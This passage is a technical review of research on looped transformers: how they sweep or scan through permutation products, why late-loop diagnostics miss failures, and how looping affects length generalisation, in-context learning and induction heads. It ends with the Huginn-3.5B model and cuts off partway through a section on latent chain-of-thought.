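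Some models trained with a budget of about $\log_2 n + 3$ loops, which requires a different speed at each length. For 32 shuffles it allows eight loops, so the sweep would need to cover four positions per loop, while for eight shuffles it allows six loops and requires little more than one. The models compromised at about two. At that speed, eight loops settle the first 16 of 32 positions, and 16 loops settle all of them. Giving such a model more loops than it ever had in training should therefore rescue the late positions, and it did: average accuracy at 32 shuffles rose from 69% with eight loops to 97% with 16. (It was above 50% at eight loops partly because some runs were faster than two positions per loop.)

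The $S_5$ models advanced one position per loop, and their accuracy matched the predictions from that rate more closely. On 32 shuffles, they should have settled 12.5% of the positions after four loops, 25% after eight, 50% after 16 and 100% after 32. Their measured accuracies were 13%, 26%, 51% and 99%.

The rule has exceptions. Parity models never went slower than about one position per loop, however many loops they had, perhaps because attention can combine several bits without extra computation. $A_5$ models reached only about 2.5 positions per loop when the loop budget required four. On one further task, models followed the rule when the budget was large but did not use the sweep at all when it was small.

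Theoretical difficulty didn't predict which tasks the models could learn. $A_5$ and $S_5$ are equally hard in the sense of the constant-depth theorem, but looped models learned $A_5$ in 8 of 22 runs and never learned $S_5$ with the standard training schedule. The obstacle was the size of the multiplication table. The smallest models took about 500 training steps to learn to combine two permutations in $S_4$ and 4,000 in $A_5$, and they still couldn't do it in $S_5$ after 40,000. A larger model learned $S_5$ in all ten runs when its first stage of training, on pairs alone, was extended.

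Zhang and colleagues took four $A_5$ models that swept one position per loop and trained them further with the tighter logarithmic budget. All four kept the sweep and doubled its speed, although training from scratch with that budget often failed. Forcing models to work serially, by revealing each shuffle only at its own loop, was much less effective. Those models learned parity but none of the shuffle tasks.

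These results come from a preprint. The models had at most 25 million parameters and were trained only on synthetic sequences, and Zhang and colleagues exclude language models such as Huginn and Ouro from their claims. Several of the budgets in the table are based on only two runs.

### Untied transformers and the parallel scan

Zhang and colleagues contrast the sweep with untied transformers, which they say learn parallel scans on the same family of tasks. They cite Liu and colleagues for this claim and didn't measure it themselves. Liu and colleagues showed that untied transformers with at most 16 layers can track sequences of 100 steps, including products in $A_5$ and $S_5$, with over 99% accuracy in the best of 20 runs. These networks have too few layers to sweep one position per layer, but Liu and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the trained networks use the algorithms in their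 proofs.

Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, whose layers don't share weights, on lists of 100 shuffles of three or five items. They then changed the first shuffle in a list, restored the original hidden states at all positions up to some point in one layer, and checked whether the original answer returned. In a scan, information about the first shuffle travels twice as far with each round, so bringing the answer back in later layers should require restoring a longer stretch. The trained models showed this pattern. In some runs the model first computed whether the combined shuffle was odd or even, then used a scan for the rest. No run showed signs of a step-by-step sweep. Li and colleagues caution that a model running a scan must show the signs of a scan they tested for, but that those signs don't prove it runs one.

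Depth requirements fit the same explanation. Merrill and Sabharwal trained untied transformers of 6 to 24 layers on $A_5$ and recorded the longest input that the best run at each depth could handle. An input of length $n$ required about $4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$ layers. By that formula, 12 layers are enough for about 55 shuffles and 24 layers for about 310, whereas doubling the depth of a sweep would only double the number of shuffles it could handle.

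Whether weight sharing causes the difference is less certain. Zhang and colleagues argue that the loop could run a scan but that training tends to produce the sweep instead. But the looped scan of Merrill and Sabharwal repeats a block of eight layers and adds nine more at the end, while the looped models in the experiments have blocks of only two or four layers. Nobody has shown that a block this small can run a scan on these tasks.

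A scan is also more awkward to run in a loop because each round has to attend twice as far back as the one before. An untied transformer can build the right distance into each layer, but a looped block has to compute which round it is in. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs eight layers per round when the weights repeat and four when they don't. Still, the linear-attention loop that learned to find connected points tripled its reach with every loop, so a looped model can sometimes overcome this difficulty.

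Zhang and colleagues kept the effective depth at 12 and varied how many of the layers had separate weights. When the number of parameters was fixed, untying the weights lowered accuracy on 64 shuffles in $S_4$ from 21% to 15%, and models with three or more sets of weights failed to learn $A_5$. When the width was fixed, so that untied models had more parameters, untying helped slightly. These tests measured accuracy, not which algorithm the models used, and every score was low.

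### Why late loops reveal so little

Researchers often test what a loop does by skipping it, or by comparing the computation in successive loops. Zhang and colleagues prove that both tests fail once the model has reached a fixed point. Let $G$ be the map that one loop applies to the hidden state for a given prompt, and suppose that the state reaches a fixed point $h^*$ at loop $\tau^*$. Since $G(h^*) = h^*$, any number of further loops also gives $h^*$. If the model skips $k$ of its $T$ loops, it applies $G$ only $T-k$ times, and

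$$G^{\,T-k}(h_0) = h^* \qquad\text{whenever}\qquad T-k \ge \tau^* .$$

After loop $\tau^*$ the state is always $h^*$, so the output doesn't change and successive loops look alike. One common way to compare loops uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the state affects the next state. The Jacobian is the same for every loop after $\tau^*$, as is any other quantity computed from the state.

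Skipping one loop can't distinguish a model that finds all its answers in a single loop from one that sweeps for 16 loops, if both have 24 available. Neither model's output changes, which shows only that each had a loop to spare. It doesn't matter whether the skipped loop is early or late, because every loop applies the same map, and skipping loop 3 or loop 20 leaves the same 23 applications.

Real models may only come close to a fixed point. The proof extends to this case if a loop shrinks small differences between states, because late measurements are then nearly identical.

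Zhang and colleagues first found the problem in 64 looped models trained on parity and on adding one to a binary number. All 64 had perfect accuracy at the training lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1, and from 0.10 to 0.95 among models that differed only in their random seed. The usual measurements did not reveal these differences. In all 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping one loop preserved every correct answer. The similarity of Jacobians between successive loops was between 0.85 and 0.99, and no measure of similarity between loops had a rank correlation above 0.32 with accuracy on longer inputs. Over the last third of the loops, the hidden state changed by less than 1% per loop in every model, so the models were close to the situation in the proof.

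Measurements from the early loops were better predictors. In three groups of 16 models, Zhang and colleagues used only inputs of up to 32 positions to predict accuracy on longer ones. That accuracy had rank correlations of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58 with whether the sweep reached the end of a 32-position input within its budget, and of $-0.02$, $-0.77$ and $0.01$ with the similarity of successive hidden states.

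The $-0.77$ correlation comes from the $A_5$ models, which either learned the task or failed completely, two outcomes that late measurements can distinguish. Jacobian similarity also had a correlation of $-0.61$ in the $S_4$ group, so late measurements are sometimes informative there too. Finishing the sweep at the training length is close to having learned the task properly, so it is a less surprising predictor than the correlations suggest. The preprint's main text gives the longer test lengths as 64 and 128, but its appendix gives 32 and 64.

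### Corrupting the state during the sweep

Convergence time measures when an answer becomes readable, which may be after the model has computed it. To check that the sweep is part of the computation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one position after a given loop and let the remaining loops run. Later positions kept their answers if the sweep had already passed them, but gave wrong answers if it had not. The boundary between these two groups moved forward with each loop at the speed measured separately for that model.

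They also report that the damage never spread to earlier positions, but this would be true of any algorithm. The models have no position encodings, so they can recover the order of the shuffles only if each position cannot attend to later ones, and that restriction also keeps damage from spreading backward.

An $A_5$ model trained with $n$ loops almost always repaired the answer at the corrupted position itself in the next loops, but the $S_4$ and $S_5$ models tested left it wrong in at least 95% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues copied the finished part of one input's sweep into a run on another input, an $S_4$ model kept the copied answers and the $A_5$ model restored its own. The $S_4$ model seems to compute each product once and store it, while the $A_5$ model keeps checking its answers against the prompt.

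### The harm from too many loops

More loops help until the sweep reaches the last position, after which they can lower accuracy. For the $S_4$ models trained with the logarithmic budget, average accuracy on 32 shuffles was 38% with four loops, 97% with 16 and 78% with 48. The $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ models fell from about 75% to 5% over the same range. Extra loops would not change the output at an exact fixed point, so these models reach a state that drifts slowly away from the right answers. Models trained with larger budgets were more stable.

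Bansal and colleagues named this problem overthinking in 2022 and reduced it with input injection. But Kohli and colleagues found that input injection didn't prevent overthinking when their models followed chains of stored facts. Varying the number of loops during training helped more, and the model's margin in favour of the correct answer then shrank much more slowly.

Training a model to settle at a fixed point isn't always appropriate either. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a model simulating a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that updates by a fixed rule, must keep advancing for as long as it runs. Even so, a stabilising technique designed to produce fixed points helped on this task, and the model with it stayed accurate to a depth of 60 in every run. A model computing a running product has to keep advancing until the last position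 and then stop changing.

If the sweep covers $v$ positions per loop, it finishes after about $n/v$ loops, so the budget rule suggests stopping then. Zhang and colleagues can estimate $v$ from inputs of the training length. On longer inputs, stopping at that point was nearly as accurate as choosing the best number of loops in hindsight.

Waiting until the output stops changing is less reliable. Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stopped their models too early, when the output was steady but still uncertain, and that also requiring a confident prediction gave better results. A sweep could cause a model to stop too early in this way, because the output at the last position may hardly change until the sweep reaches it.

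### Inputs longer than those in training

Length generalisation is the ability to solve inputs longer than any in training. In the $S_4$ models, which had trained on at most 32 shuffles, it improved as sweeps slowed to one position per loop, but was worse at half a position per loop. On 64 shuffles, with extra loops, models that covered four positions per loop solved 0% of the input before their first error, compared with 19% at two positions, 98% at one and 55% at half. On a public benchmark for parity, two of four runs trained on 32 bits were still almost perfect at 128 bits but failed completely at 256, and the other two failed at 64. Convolutional networks solve the same benchmark at 512 bits, perhaps because each step can use only nearby information.

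In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) investigate why longer inputs work at first and then fail. Their main task is again to follow chains of stored facts, with at most 11 relations in training. They compare two existing designs. The matched design uses input injection and one loop per input token. The decoupled design, from Kohli and colleagues, has no input injection and randomly varies the number of loops during training.

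The two designs learned different procedures. In the decoupled model, the intermediate entities appear at successive positions in the text, advancing one or two positions per loop. The matched model keeps the current entity at the final position and moves its attention along the list, bringing in one relation per loop.

Both models keep using their procedures on questions longer than those in training. When Liang and colleagues replaced the matched model's current entity with one from another prompt, the model applied the next relation in its own prompt to the new entity, even at hops beyond those seen in training. In the decoupled model, changing the entity at the fifth position of a 14-hop question produced the corresponding new answer 73% of the time.

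An entity can be readable from a hidden state without being usable in the next step. In the decoupled model, Liang and colleagues took an entity's hidden state after several more loops. The output layer still identified the entity 97% of the time, but the score for the next step fell from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding one fixed vector to the old state raised the score to 0.70, and subtracting the same vector from a fresh state lowered it to 0.03. Convergence time and the logit lens can't detect whether a state is usable, since both rely on what can be decoded through the output layer.

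On very long inputs, the states deteriorate. With 30 tokens in the prompt, the matched model got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. Replacing its current state with the one from a 20-token version of the same prompt raised this to 84%, so the mechanism for taking a step still worked and the errors came from the state it acted on. Errors also tend to persist, because neither model reliably recovers from a wrong intermediate result. If each step goes wrong with probability $h$ and errors are never repaired, the chance of completing $K$ steps is $(1-h)^K$. With an error rate of 1%, this chance is 74% for 30 steps and 37% for 100. In the trained models, the error rate can also rise with length, which makes accuracy fall faster.

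Success on longer inputs doesn't prove that a model computes every intermediate result. Liang and colleagues also trained models to compute $s_k = (s_{k-1}x_k + 1) \bmod M$ repeatedly. For $M = 50$, models gave correct answers on longer inputs, although many of the earlier values of $s_k$ were hard to find in their hidden states. The task lets a model discard information. If the next multiplier is 10, for example, 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model doesn't need to distinguish them. Both designs generalised less often when $M$ was prime, where multiplying by anything except zero keeps different values distinct. Shuffles never merge two different orders into one, so this shortcut isn't available on the tasks of Zhang and colleagues, which also require the correct product at every position.

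## Induction heads in looped language models

Ordinary language models develop induction heads early in training. Looping gives a model another way to process its prompt, so it could do some of what these heads do. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether it does in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained looped and untied models on the same text, compared how much each gained from its context, and removed attention heads to see which ones mattered.

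### Three models with 36 layer applications

The main comparison is between three models that all apply 36 layers to every token. One is an untied transformer. Another, the looped model, has 28 distinct layers, made up of a ten-layer prelude, an eight-layer block that runs twice, and a ten-layer coda.

The third model grows to the same depth during training. It starts with four layers, and at intervals the researchers copy its four middle layers and insert the copies. For example, layers 0 to 7 become 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. Each copy starts with the same weights as its original, but the two then train independently, so the finished model is an untied transformer. It takes about 26% less computation to train because it has fewer layers for much of training. If it behaves like the looped model, the behaviour can't depend on keeping the weights tied.

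All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The table includes their accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test with 57 subjects, and on nine other multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Distinct layers | Parameters | Nine benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 36 | about 3 billion | 61.33% | 39.15% |
| Grown | 36 | about 3 billion | 62.89% | 39.28% |
| Looped | 28 | 2.45 billion | 60.53% | 38.32% |

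The looped model performs slightly worse than the untied model, which is unsurprising given that it has about a fifth fewer parameters. This size difference complicates every comparison between the two.

### Gains from a longer context

Kapl and colleagues first measured the drop in loss between roughly the 50th and the 500th token of a text, the measure Olsson and colleagues prefer. Both the grown and the looped model had a larger drop than the untied model. The grown model predicted early tokens worse than the untied model but caught up at around the 1,000th token and was better from then on. The looped model's loss stayed higher than the untied model's throughout the 4,096 tokens of context.

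A model can gain more from context and still make worse predictions. Suppose the untied model's loss falls from 3.00 on early tokens to 2.50 on later ones, while the looped model's falls from 3.10 to 2.55. The looped model gains 0.55, compared with 0.50, but only because its disadvantage shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. The measured gain from context also fell during training in all three models, because their predictions improved more on early tokens than on later ones.

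The looped model's smaller size might explain the pattern. At the start of a text, a model has little context and relies mostly on what its weights store, so a model that stores less should do worst there. In *SMELT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested looping without this difference in size. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which every layer has many MLPs, called experts, and selects eight of them for each token. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but hardly changes the computation per token.

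Wang and colleagues' looped models run the middle half of the layers twice. To offset the extra computation, they shortened the hidden vectors, then added experts to restore the lost parameters. In one pair of models, the untied model has 12 layers, vectors of length 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its six middle layers twice, with vectors of length 1,056 and 288 experts per layer. It uses 2.9% more computation per token and has 0.4% more parameters, and its memory for stored keys and values is within 4% of the untied model's.

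With these budgets matched, the looped models had a lower loss at every size tested. According to curves fitted to the results, they needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation to reach the same loss. Their advantage was about 1.5 times as large on documents longer than 256 tokens as on shorter ones. Enlarging an untied model reduced loss about equally on short and long documents, and adding experts helped slightly more on short ones. A shortage of parameters is therefore unlikely to explain all of the looped model's extra gain from context in Kapl's comparison, although document length and token position aren't the same.

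The evidence from few-shot prompts is more mixed. On 16 tasks, the looped models of Wang and colleagues led by 0.9 percentage points without examples and by 1.9 points with one, and the lead stayed about the same up to eight examples. Kapl and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. The looped model scored higher than the untied one throughout, but the gap had almost closed at eight examples. Looping therefore raised accuracy on GSM8K without making the examples more useful. The grown model's lead, however, widened to about seven points. On a separate set of 19 tasks with ten examples each, the looped model scored close to the untied one.

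Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, had reported a clearer benefit in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. On simple reasoning tasks, such as finding a variable's value after several assignments, looped and grown models often improved with more examples, while the untied model improved little or not at all. More examples did not help any model on some of these tasks.

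### Learning an unfamiliar language from the prompt

Ordinary text mixes many uses of context, so Kapl and colleagues also trained small models on RegBench, a test that Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each prompt contains ten or more strings from one artificial language, generated by a finite automaton. This is a simple machine that moves between a few states, each of which allows only one to three next symbols. The test languages never appear in training, so the model has to work out from the prompt which symbols may come next.

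The score is the total variation distance between the model's prediction and an even split over the allowed symbols,

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac12 \sum_v |p(v) - q(v)| ,$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's probability for symbol $v$ and $q(v)$ is its share in the even split. Suppose two symbols are allowed, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 and puts the remaining 0.1 on a forbidden symbol. The distance is half of $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1$, which is 0.3. A perfect prediction scores zero.

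All the models applied 12 layers, and the looped one ran two layers six times. On average over four training runs, the looped and grown models came closer to the correct distribution than the untied model. Their advantage appeared after about 15 symbols of the first string and was largest around the fourth string.

The grown model had the same width as the untied one, so width can't explain its advantage. The looped model was twice as wide, because Kapl and colleagues chose the width that worked best for each design. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation in a layer, so the looped model's result may be partly due to its greater width rather than its loops alone.

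### In-context and in-weights learning

A model can answer a question from its prompt or from an association stored in its weights. Storing such associations is called in-weights learning, and it can compete with in-context learning when either would give the right answer during training.

Kapl and colleagues studied this competition with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters in 1,623 classes. The model sees eight images with labels and must then label a ninth. In the main experiment, every class kept the same label throughout training, and the eight examples always included the class of the ninth image. The model could either match the new image to an example or remember the label. Two tests then measured these abilities separately:

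- The in-context test used ten classes that were absent from training and gave them new labels in every prompt, so stored labels were no help.
- The in-weights test used familiar classes but left the class in question out of the eight examples, so the model had to remember its label.

Accuracy on the in-context test rose early, then gradually declined as accuracy on the in-weights test improved. Singh and colleagues described this loss of in-context learning in 2023. Over 40 million training steps, a four-layer block looped three times and a model grown from four layers to 12 both kept more of their in-context ability than an untied 12-layer model, and both stored fewer associations.

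An untied model with only four layers scored about the same as the grown model on both tests. The looped model matched the grown model on the in-context test but did much worse on the in-weights test. Looping therefore seems to have added little in-context ability beyond what four untied layers already had, and it reduced the storage of associations. Some of the apparent benefit of looping may come from having few distinct layers.

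In a second experiment, the labels changed in every training prompt, so memorizing them never helped. The looped model, the grown model and the four-layer untied model all learned to use the examples sooner than the 12-layer untied model did, but all four were almost perfect by a million steps.

Kapl and colleagues suggest that copying or repeating an early context-based solution may make it harder for stored associations to replace that solution, but they haven't tested this explanation directly. In *From Growing to Looping*, a looped language model with 12 distinct layers and an effective depth of 24 was worse than an untied 24-layer model at answering questions from memory (17.0 vs. 18.6). The looped model did better on the reasoning tasks (39.9% vs. 34.6%) but worse on questions about a passage in the prompt, so a preference for context over memory doesn't explain all of its results.

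### Function-vector heads

Induction heads copy tokens, but many few-shot tasks, such as translating a new word, require an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. Function-vector heads help with these tasks. Their outputs encode the task, and researchers can add these outputs to a model's hidden state to make it perform the task without useful examples in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types of head in 12 untied language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they first recorded each head's average output $\bar a_t$ on prompts for a task $t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which gives a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ that no longer demonstrates the task. Finally, they replaced the head's output with the recorded average and measured the change in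 the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{\mathrm{FV}} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

If the correct answer has a probability of 5% on the corrupted prompt and 20% after the replacement, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. The overall score is the average of these scores over many prompts and tasks.

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score barely overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads, and in seven of the 12 models they did not overlap. However, most function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% of other heads, and most induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. An experiment that removes the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove heads that encode the task.

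To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt few-shot accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads did. When they removed function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy fell sharply. By contrast, in models with more than 345 million parameters, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token depended more on induction heads, though less so in larger models.

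These results weaken the conclusion that Crosbie and Shutova drew from removing induction heads without this control. They don't settle the question for every task, since Crosbie and Shutova tested letter patterns on a different model. The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures how much a head helps on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention on repeated random tokens. However, Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks to select the heads and to test them.

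In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads and then lost that behaviour, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

### Induction heads in both loops

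Kapl and colleagues looked for both types of head in their three language models. They identified induction heads by their prefix-matching scores, as Crosbie and Shutova did. A head in the looped block gets two scores, one per loop, because the same weights are applied to different input each time. With 16 heads per layer and 36 layer applications, each model has 576 scores.

The twelve highest scores averaged about the same in the looped model as in the untied model, so looping neither removed induction heads nor strengthened the top ones. Many of the strong heads in the shared block scored high in both loops. The shared weights make this likely but don't guarantee it, since the second loop starts from a hidden state that the block has already changed.

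In the grown model, the strongest induction heads also recurred at regular intervals. Ten of the top twelve descended from two heads in the original four-layer model, both strong induction heads before the first layers were copied. The grown model ended with a higher average score than the other two models. Function-vector heads also recurred in both the looped and the grown model, but they developed later.

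This experiment doesn't test whether a single looped layer can implement both halves of the induction circuit. Ten prelude layers run before the looped block, so an earlier layer can supply the information that an induction head needs, and the recurring heads already match prefixes in the first loop.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a different architecture, in which a dedicated copying component can replace some induction heads. At a sequence length of 128, a model of this kind with 1.7 billion parameters had four induction heads in the rest of its network, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and it was better at copying random sequences. The looped model of Kapl and colleagues had no comparable drop in induction scores.

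### The effect of removing heads

To test how much the models depend on these heads, Kapl and colleagues replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of them with their average values, sparing the top 2% of the other type as Yin and Steinhardt had done. In the looped model, they ranked each head's two applications separately, so a head's output could be replaced in the second loop but left intact in the first.

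Removing larger shares of induction heads reduced both few-shot performance and the gain from context between the 50th and 500th tokens more in the looped and grown models than in the untied one. This is the main evidence that looping makes a model depend more on induction heads. But in all three models, removing function-vector heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, so Yin and Steinhardt's finding holds for the looped model too.

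With 9% of the heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. In the looped and grown models, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads later in the text, but in the untied model function-vector heads mattered more throughout.

The larger drop could also occur because the untied model spreads the same copying work over more heads, so that removing the highest-ranked ones leaves more of it intact. Induction would then be more concentrated in the looped model, but the looped model would not do more of it overall. The results on heads in language models are also limited because Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each design at each size, although they ran several training runs for their small RegBench and Omniglot models.

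Wang and colleagues' results hint at what the second loop adds. In their models, heads attend to many of the same tokens in both loops, but in the second they put less weight on the attention sink, the first token of a text, which often attracts attention regardless of its content. In one head they examined on a task that requires closing brackets in the right order, attention to the first token fell from 0.60 in the first loop to 0.02 in the second, while attention to the answers in the examples rose from 0.24 to 0.85.

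These figures come from one prompt with four examples, and Wang and colleagues chose the head whose removal hurt task performance most. Attention to the first token also fell in nearly all heads on ordinary text. More attention to the examples might help explain why the looped models did better on few-shot prompts, but Wang and colleagues call their measurements descriptive and don't identify a cause. They also didn't test whether the heads involved were induction heads.

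### A fixed budget of two loops

The looped model of Kapl and colleagues runs its block twice in both training and use, and 20 of its 36 layer applications lie outside the block. Its induction heads might perform the same operation in both loops, or the second loop might build on what the first retrieved. Removing the same heads from only the first loop, and then from only the second, could distinguish these possibilities, but Kapl and colleagues report no such comparison.

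The experiment also can't show how induction heads behave when the number of loops varies. In *From Growing to Looping*, a model trained with four loops gained nothing from further loops on the variable-assignment task. Grown models had never trained with loops, but repeating a block of four middle layers at inference improved their accuracy on a copying task, in some cases doubling it. One extra repetition brought most of the gain, two usually worked best, and more than two often lowered accuracy. Training with shared weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use extra loops.

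Wang and colleagues compared models trained with two, three and four loops and found that two gave the lowest loss. But they kept the total computation fixed, so each additional loop required a narrower model. The comparison therefore tests how best to divide a given amount of training computation between loops and width. It doesn't show what a third loop would do in a model of the same width.

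## Huginn-3.5B: a language model with a variable number of loops

Huginn-3.5B is a looped language model that can run a different number of loops on each prompt. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. They wanted to know whether a model could use more computation on hard questions without writing out its reasoning.

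The model has a two-layer prelude, a four-layer looped block and a two-layer coda. For a prompt $x$ and $r$ loops, it computes

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 = \text{random noise}, \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

The prelude $P$ turns the prompt into vectors $e$, the looped block $R$ updates the hidden state $s$, and the coda $C$ converts the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token. With $r$ loops, the effective depth is $2 + 4r + 2$ layers, which is 20 at four loops and 132 at 32. The looped block contains about 1.5 billion of the model's 3.5 billion parameters.

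Every loop receives $e$ again, and a learned matrix merges it with the current state. In small models, adding the two worked equally well, but the learned matrix worked best at full size. Geiping and colleagues justify input injection by analogy with gradient descent, in which every step depends on the data as well as the current estimate. The random starting state encourages the model to reach the same result wherever it starts.

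### Training with random loop counts

Geiping and colleagues drew a new number of loops for each training step, using

$$\tau \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\log \bar r - \tfrac12\sigma^2,\; \sigma\right), \qquad r \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(e^{\tau}) + 1,$$

with $\bar r = 32$ and $\sigma = 1/2$. The average is about 32 loops, most draws fall below it, and a few are much larger. According to this formula, about 95% of the values of $e^\tau$ lie between 11 and 75, so training almost never stopped after four loops or fewer. If the model does badly with so few loops, lack of practice may be part of the reason.

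Training saves memory by backpropagating through only the last eight loops. In a pass with 32 loops, the first 24 affect the answer but contribute no gradient. Their weights are still updated because all the loops share them, and the prelude receives a gradient at every training step because its output enters every loop. But if the fifth loop produces an intermediate result that helps the 32nd, no gradient reaches the fifth loop to reinforce it.

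Two earlier attempts to train the model at full size failed. In the first, the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical, so the model made the same prediction everywhere. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and its predictions were equally good after one loop and 32. The third attempt succeeded with extra normalisation and a lower learning rate. Training with random loop counts is therefore not enough to make a language model use its loops.

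### Accuracy with more loops

The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of loops on three multiple-choice tests. SciQ mostly tests recall of scientific facts, ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and MMLU is a broader exam-style test. Random guessing gives 25% on each.

| Loops | Effective depth | SciQ | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1% | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 84.8% | 57.2% | 23.3% |
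| 16 | 68 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 31.4% |

On the two easier tests, most of the gain comes in the first few loops. MMLU accuracy stays at chance level for longer and is still rising at 32 loops. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the model also wrote out its reasoning. It solved none of them with one loop and 34.8% with 32 under strict marking (42.1% under lenient marking).

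Some of the published figures may not be comparable across loop counts. Geiping and colleagues report that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, is close to its peak after eight loops, but their results list 45% at eight loops and 65% at 32. Different scoring methods could explain the gap, since the test software can report accuracy with or without an adjustment for answer length.

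They also trained a model of the same design that passes through the looped block only once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 1.8% of the GSM8K problems, while Huginn at the same stage solved 9.0% with 32 loops. The relative gap was smaller on SciQ (73.2% and 80.6%). These results show that the additional computation helps, especially on harder tasks, but not that weight sharing does, because the comparison model applies eight layers and Huginn applies 132. Testing weight sharing would require an untied model with 132 layers, but that model would also have far more parameters.

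Loops beyond the training average seem to add little. An appendix to *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) lists Huginn's accuracy at up to 256 loops when given no examples. On a task labelled "circuit", accuracy rose from zero at four loops to 45% at 32, then stayed there. On one labelled "hops", it never exceeded 0.2%. The paper draws no conclusions from these figures because Huginn did not meet the paper's minimum standard on any task.

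### Loops and examples in the prompt

The experiment most relevant to in-context learning varies both the number of loops and the number of examples in the prompt. Geiping and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, and recorded how many loops Huginn needed before its accuracy stopped rising:

- without examples, about 8 to 12 loops;
- with one example, about 20;
- with 25 to 50 examples, about 32.

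They infer that the model uses the additional loops to extract more information from the examples. This would be consistent with the looped regression models, in which every loop uses the examples again to improve the fit. It also goes beyond the two-loop model of Kapl and colleagues, which couldn't show whether more examples require more loops.

However, the examples also lengthen the prompt, and a longer prompt might need more loops regardless of its content. Geiping and colleagues report no control for this, such as prompts padded with irrelevant text or examples with shuffled answers. The examples may also mainly demonstrate the format, since one science question rarely contains the answer to another. A task with a new rule in every prompt, such as the artificial languages of RegBench, would better test whether the model uses its loops to learn a rule.

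In a second experiment, Geiping and colleagues added a relevant fact to each question in OpenBookQA, another science test. Huginn's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 49.2%. They suggest that looped models memorise less but reason better about the information they are given, though Huginn's 11-point gain isn't unusual. Pythia-12B, an ordinary transformer, gained 12.6 points from the same facts, and the other ordinary models gained between 5.0 and 11.6.

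### Orbits and drifts in the hidden state

Geiping and colleagues also ran the model for 128 loops and measured how far the hidden state after each loop was from the last state, which they treated as an approximate end point. The state converged at different speeds for different tokens in the same sentence. When a user asked an unsafe question, it converged most slowly at the words that made the question unsafe. The model was not trained to produce these differences, since every token in a training text received the same number of loops.

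To see the shape of the paths, the researchers projected them onto the six directions in which the states varied most. Many tokens moved to a fixed point. Others, including the token "3" in a mathematics problem about a three-egg omelette, circled in what the researchers call orbits. A few, called sliders, drifted steadily in one direction. The same shapes appeared from different random starting states, so they depend on the prompt, not the initial noise.

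The proposed explanations are tentative. Small transformers trained on arithmetic sometimes represent numbers as positions on a circle, and Geiping and colleagues suggest that the orbits could serve a similar purpose. They also suggest that a slider could let the model count its loops. But orbits also appeared on ordinary words such as "makes", and the researchers did not test whether changing a path changes the answer.

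Orbits can also arise without representing anything. Near a fixed point $s^*$, a loop acts approximately as

$$s_{i+1} - s^* \approx J\,(s_i - s^*),$$

where the matrix $J$ is the block's Jacobian. If $J$ turns some pair of directions by 30 degrees and shrinks them by 2%, the state goes around once every 12 loops and is still at 78% of its original distance after one full turn. On a plot of a few dozen loops, this would look like an orbit, though it is only a slow approach to a fixed point. Fixed points are common in looped language models. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, find that in many of them each layer of the block settles at its own.

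### The search for intermediate answers

The shape of a path doesn't show which intermediate results the state contains. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues looked for such results to find out whether Huginn's loops work through steps like those a model writes out in a chain of thought before it answers. They used questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", instructed the model to give only the final answer, included four examples that did so, and ran 16 loops. Huginn answered only 19% of these simple questions correctly.

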